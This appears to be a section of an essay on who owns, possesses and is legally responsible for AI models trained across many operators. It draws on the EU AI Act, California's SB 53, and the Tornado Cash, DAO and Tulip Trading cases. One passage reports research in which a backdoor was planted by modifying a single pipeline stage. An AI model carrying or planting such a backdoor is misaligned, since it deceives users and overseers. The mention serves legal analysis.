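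If a court accepted that people can possess weights, each operator would possess a fragment. Twenty operators with one stage each would probably not possess the whole model jointly unless they had agreed to combine their fragments, since none of them controls the others' disks. If a coordinator could use a software update to make every node upload its fragment, and intended to do so, it might have constructive possession of all the fragments. Nobody would need to argue constructive possession for Pluralis-8B, because the company's own machines stored every stage.

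A person or company can be legally responsible for something they neither own nor possess. For example, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product years after selling it. The table applies ownership, possession and responsibility by analogy to the people involved with a split model, since no court appears to have ruled on such a model.

| Role | May own | May possess | May be responsible for |
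|---|---|---|---|
| Node operator | the computer, and a share of the model if a contract grants one | one fragment | their own conduct, such as tampering |
| Token holder | the token and any rights attached to it | nothing in the network | the group's debts, if a court treats the holder as a partner |
| Coordinator | its software, and the model if a contract grants it | any copies it stores, perhaps fragments it can recall | the duties of a provider or developer |
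| User | rights under a contract with the gateway | the answers | what they do with the answers |

### Providers and developers

The EU's AI Act assigns its main duties regardless of who owns or possesses a model. A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. Someone who only stores a stage, holds a token or asks the model questions is not a provider under this definition.

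When several parties build a model together, it is less obvious who the provider is. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider of a consortium's model is typically the consortium's coordinator, but depending on the case it may be the consortium itself, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will use them when it enforces the Act.

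Pluralis would be the obvious provider of Pluralis-8B if it offered the model in the EU, since it designed the model, chose the text, ran the training and named the model. In a network without a coordinator, only the second possibility would remain. The phrase "other body" may cover an informal group of 200 operators, but the Commission would still have to find someone to answer its inquiries and pay any fines.

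The guidelines treat a model that generates text as general-purpose if training it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, though this is only an indication. By the usual estimate, Pluralis-8B, the best-documented divided model, took about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, roughly a quarter of the threshold, so it is probably too small to count. Covenant-72B took nearly five times the threshold by the same estimate.

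People who modify a model can also become providers. According to Freshfields, the Commission assumes a modification is significant when it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Covenant-72B, that would be about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. This measure suits companies that retrain a model but not saboteurs, because the ten operators of a stage could alter their weights with almost no computation. Ersoy and colleagues planted a backdoor by modifying only one stage.

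California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It applies to frontier developers, whom the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as those who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold about 200 times the number used to train Covenant-72B.

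The two laws could apply to different parties in the same network. Suppose one company starts a training run and another sells access to the finished model under its own brand. In California, the first company is the developer because it initiated the training, even if it never sells anything. In the EU, the second company might be the provider. The word "trained" in California's definition could also cover contributors, who did much of the training, but "initiated" describes the coordinator more clearly.

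SB 53 has stricter rules for large developers, which a California Legislature (2025) analysis describes as those with revenues above $500 million. A network that passed its income straight to thousands of contributors might never have a developer that large, however powerful its model. One of the stricter rules requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties" (Mayer Brown, 2025). In a network of strangers, any operator who saves a fragment of the weights could leak it.

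### Software that nobody can change

The main American ruling on software without an owner concerns Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hides where payments on Ethereum come from. Users pay into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address. In 2020, the developers gave up their power to change the pools through a procedure involving more than 1,100 people, which made at least 20 programs permanently unchangeable. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used the pools to launder stolen money. Six users sued the Treasury, including one who had wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

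The sanctions law, passed in 1977, lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett held for a unanimous federal appeals court that the unchangeable programs are not property. He reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that owners can normally exclude others. Nobody could keep anyone from using the pools, and the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money even under sanctions.

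The Treasury argued that the programs were both contracts and services, which its regulations list as property. Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and that with an unchangeable program there is nobody to be the second party. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which offers a contract to anyone who puts in a coin. But a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it. The programs were not services either, because a service involves human effort and these were only tools.

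The ruling interprets only one word in one law. Willett did not decide whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that can be sanctioned or whether it has an interest in the programs. He also distinguished the programs in this case from ones that someone can still change, which their developers could disconnect.

In March 2025, the Treasury asked the lower court to limit its judgment to the unchangeable programs. According to the DeFi Education Fund, the Treasury argued that the appeals court had not decided whether the other programs were property. Three days later, the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list, as it told the court in its *Notice* (2025). Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision* notes that the Treasury described this as its own choice and did not concede that the ruling required it. The users feared that the Treasury might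 restore the sanctions. In late April, the judge refused to treat the case as over and set the sanctions aside as unlawful.

The people who wrote the software could still be prosecuted. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC’s Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* notes that the ruling barely affects criminal prosecutions. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

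### When token holders become partners

Many blockchain projects have a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) instead of a company. Its members use tokens to vote on spending and changes to the software. Lawyers for these projects have argued that a DAO cannot be sued, but American courts have so far mostly disagreed.

Ooki DAO took over a trading platform from the company bZeroX. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, considered the platform's trades with borrowed money illegal. According to Proskauer, the company and its founders settled in 2022, and the CFTC then sued the DAO. The agency had no address for the DAO, so it delivered the court papers through the DAO's chat box and online forum, and the court accepted this, according to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024).

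The DAO did not defend itself and lost by default in June 2023. The court ordered it to pay $643,542 and take down its website, but did not order any individual token holder to pay. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* explains that the judge found the CFTC's allegations sufficient to establish that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued without being a company. Because nobody contested the allegations, the judgment is weak evidence of how a court would decide after hearing both sides.

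A private lawsuit over the same project went further by claiming that every token holder was a partner in the business. The plaintiffs were users who had lost money after a phishing attack on a developer of bZx DAO, Ooki's predecessor. A court allowed the claim to proceed in 2023, according to Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023).

The Lido case tested a more limited theory. Lido pools customers' currency, uses it as a stake on Ethereum and keeps 5 per cent of the rewards. Its three founders created a billion voting tokens in 2020 and gave 64 per cent of them to themselves and early investors. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued Lido and four investment firms because nobody had registered the tokens as securities.

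In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a company appearing on Lido's side argued that Lido was just autonomous software. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because the complaint described an organisation that held votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, "whether or not the persons intend" to. Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts, so a claimant can collect the full amount from one partner, who then has to recover the others' shares.

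Chhabria kept three of the four firms in the case. Paradigm had bought 10 per cent of the tokens and reportedly guided Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly had used its votes to help approve a sale of more tokens to itself. Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint showed only that it had bought tokens and exchanged compliments with Lido. On Samuels's theory, the partners are the holders with enough tokens to influence decisions, so Samuels, who held 132 tokens, was not a partner.

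At this stage, a judge has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true. Chhabria wrote that the evidence might later show a smaller partnership, perhaps only the founders, or a larger one that includes every holder. DL News quotes a lawyer saying that the order only lets the case continue and sets no precedent. No later ruling appears to have settled who the partners are.

This question matters to contributors under Long's plan for divided models because they would train a model together and earn a share of its income, which sounds much like co-owning a business for profit. By Chhabria's reasoning, someone who lends one graphics card and has no say in decisions would have a good defence, but a data centre with a large share of the votes would not. Contributors could protect themselves by forming a company with limited liability, but somebody would have to register and run it.

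### What developers owe to users

The English case *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan* concerned whether people who maintain software must use their control to help its users. Tulip Trading belonged to Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who claimed to have invented Bitcoin. The company said it had been hacked and had lost the keys to bitcoin worth billions of dollars. It wanted the developers of four Bitcoin networks to write an update to restore its access.

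The developers replied that they were a shifting group of volunteers who could not force anyone to install an update. The High Court agreed in 2022 that Tulip had no realistic case, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in February 2023. Lord Justice Birss reasoned that the developers arguably controlled the official code and made decisions on behalf of owners who had to rely on them. That might make them fiduciaries, people who must act loyally in someone else's interest. He acknowledged that such a duty would be a significant development of the law. Whether the networks were really decentralised was a question of fact for trial.

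The trial never took place. In March 2024, the High Court declared in another case that Wright was not the inventor of Bitcoin, and in its written judgment in May it found that he had forged documents on a large scale. Tulip dropped its claim that year. The Court of Appeal therefore decided only that the argument should be heard at trial, and no English court has held that developers owe this duty.

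### Should the coordinator be responsible?

None of these cases concerned an AI model, but they provide arguments for holding a coordinator responsible. A company that can update a network's software and refuse credentials to its nodes resembles a vending machine's owner, who can unplug the machine. It makes decisions that contributors and customers depend on, as Birss thought the Bitcoin developers might. It is also easier to find than hundreds of operators and better placed to prevent harm. An operator in the middle of the pipeline sees only activations and cannot tell whether the model is writing a recipe or a bomb threat.

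The main objection is that this would penalise control, which people can give up. The Treasury lost its case because Tornado Cash's developers had made the pools unchangeable. A coordinator worried about lawsuits might likewise destroy its update keys, and then nobody could easily repair a fault or stop a dangerous model. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, raised a similar concern about Ooki DAO, objecting that making token holders liable because they had voted would discourage people from taking part in governance.

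Giving up control would probably protect a coordinator less than it protected the Tornado Cash pools. Willett denies that the pools are property because nobody can keep users away from them. That reason does not apply to a divided model, because the ten operators of one stage can still refuse to serve anyone. If whoever has the upgrade key to Psyche's contract gave it up permanently, the contract might resemble the pools, but participants could still change the software and the weights on their own machines.

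Lawmakers can also make someone responsible for an act that cannot be undone. Under SB 53, whoever initiated the training of a frontier model remains its developer after giving up control. This stops companies from escaping responsibility by giving up control, but it may leave them responsible for a model they can no longer correct. Alternatively, lawmakers can require someone to keep the ability to intervene. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* cites legislation under which a DAO's programs must "be capable of upgrade or amendment", and warns that DAOs that comply may bring their programs back under the Treasury's authority.
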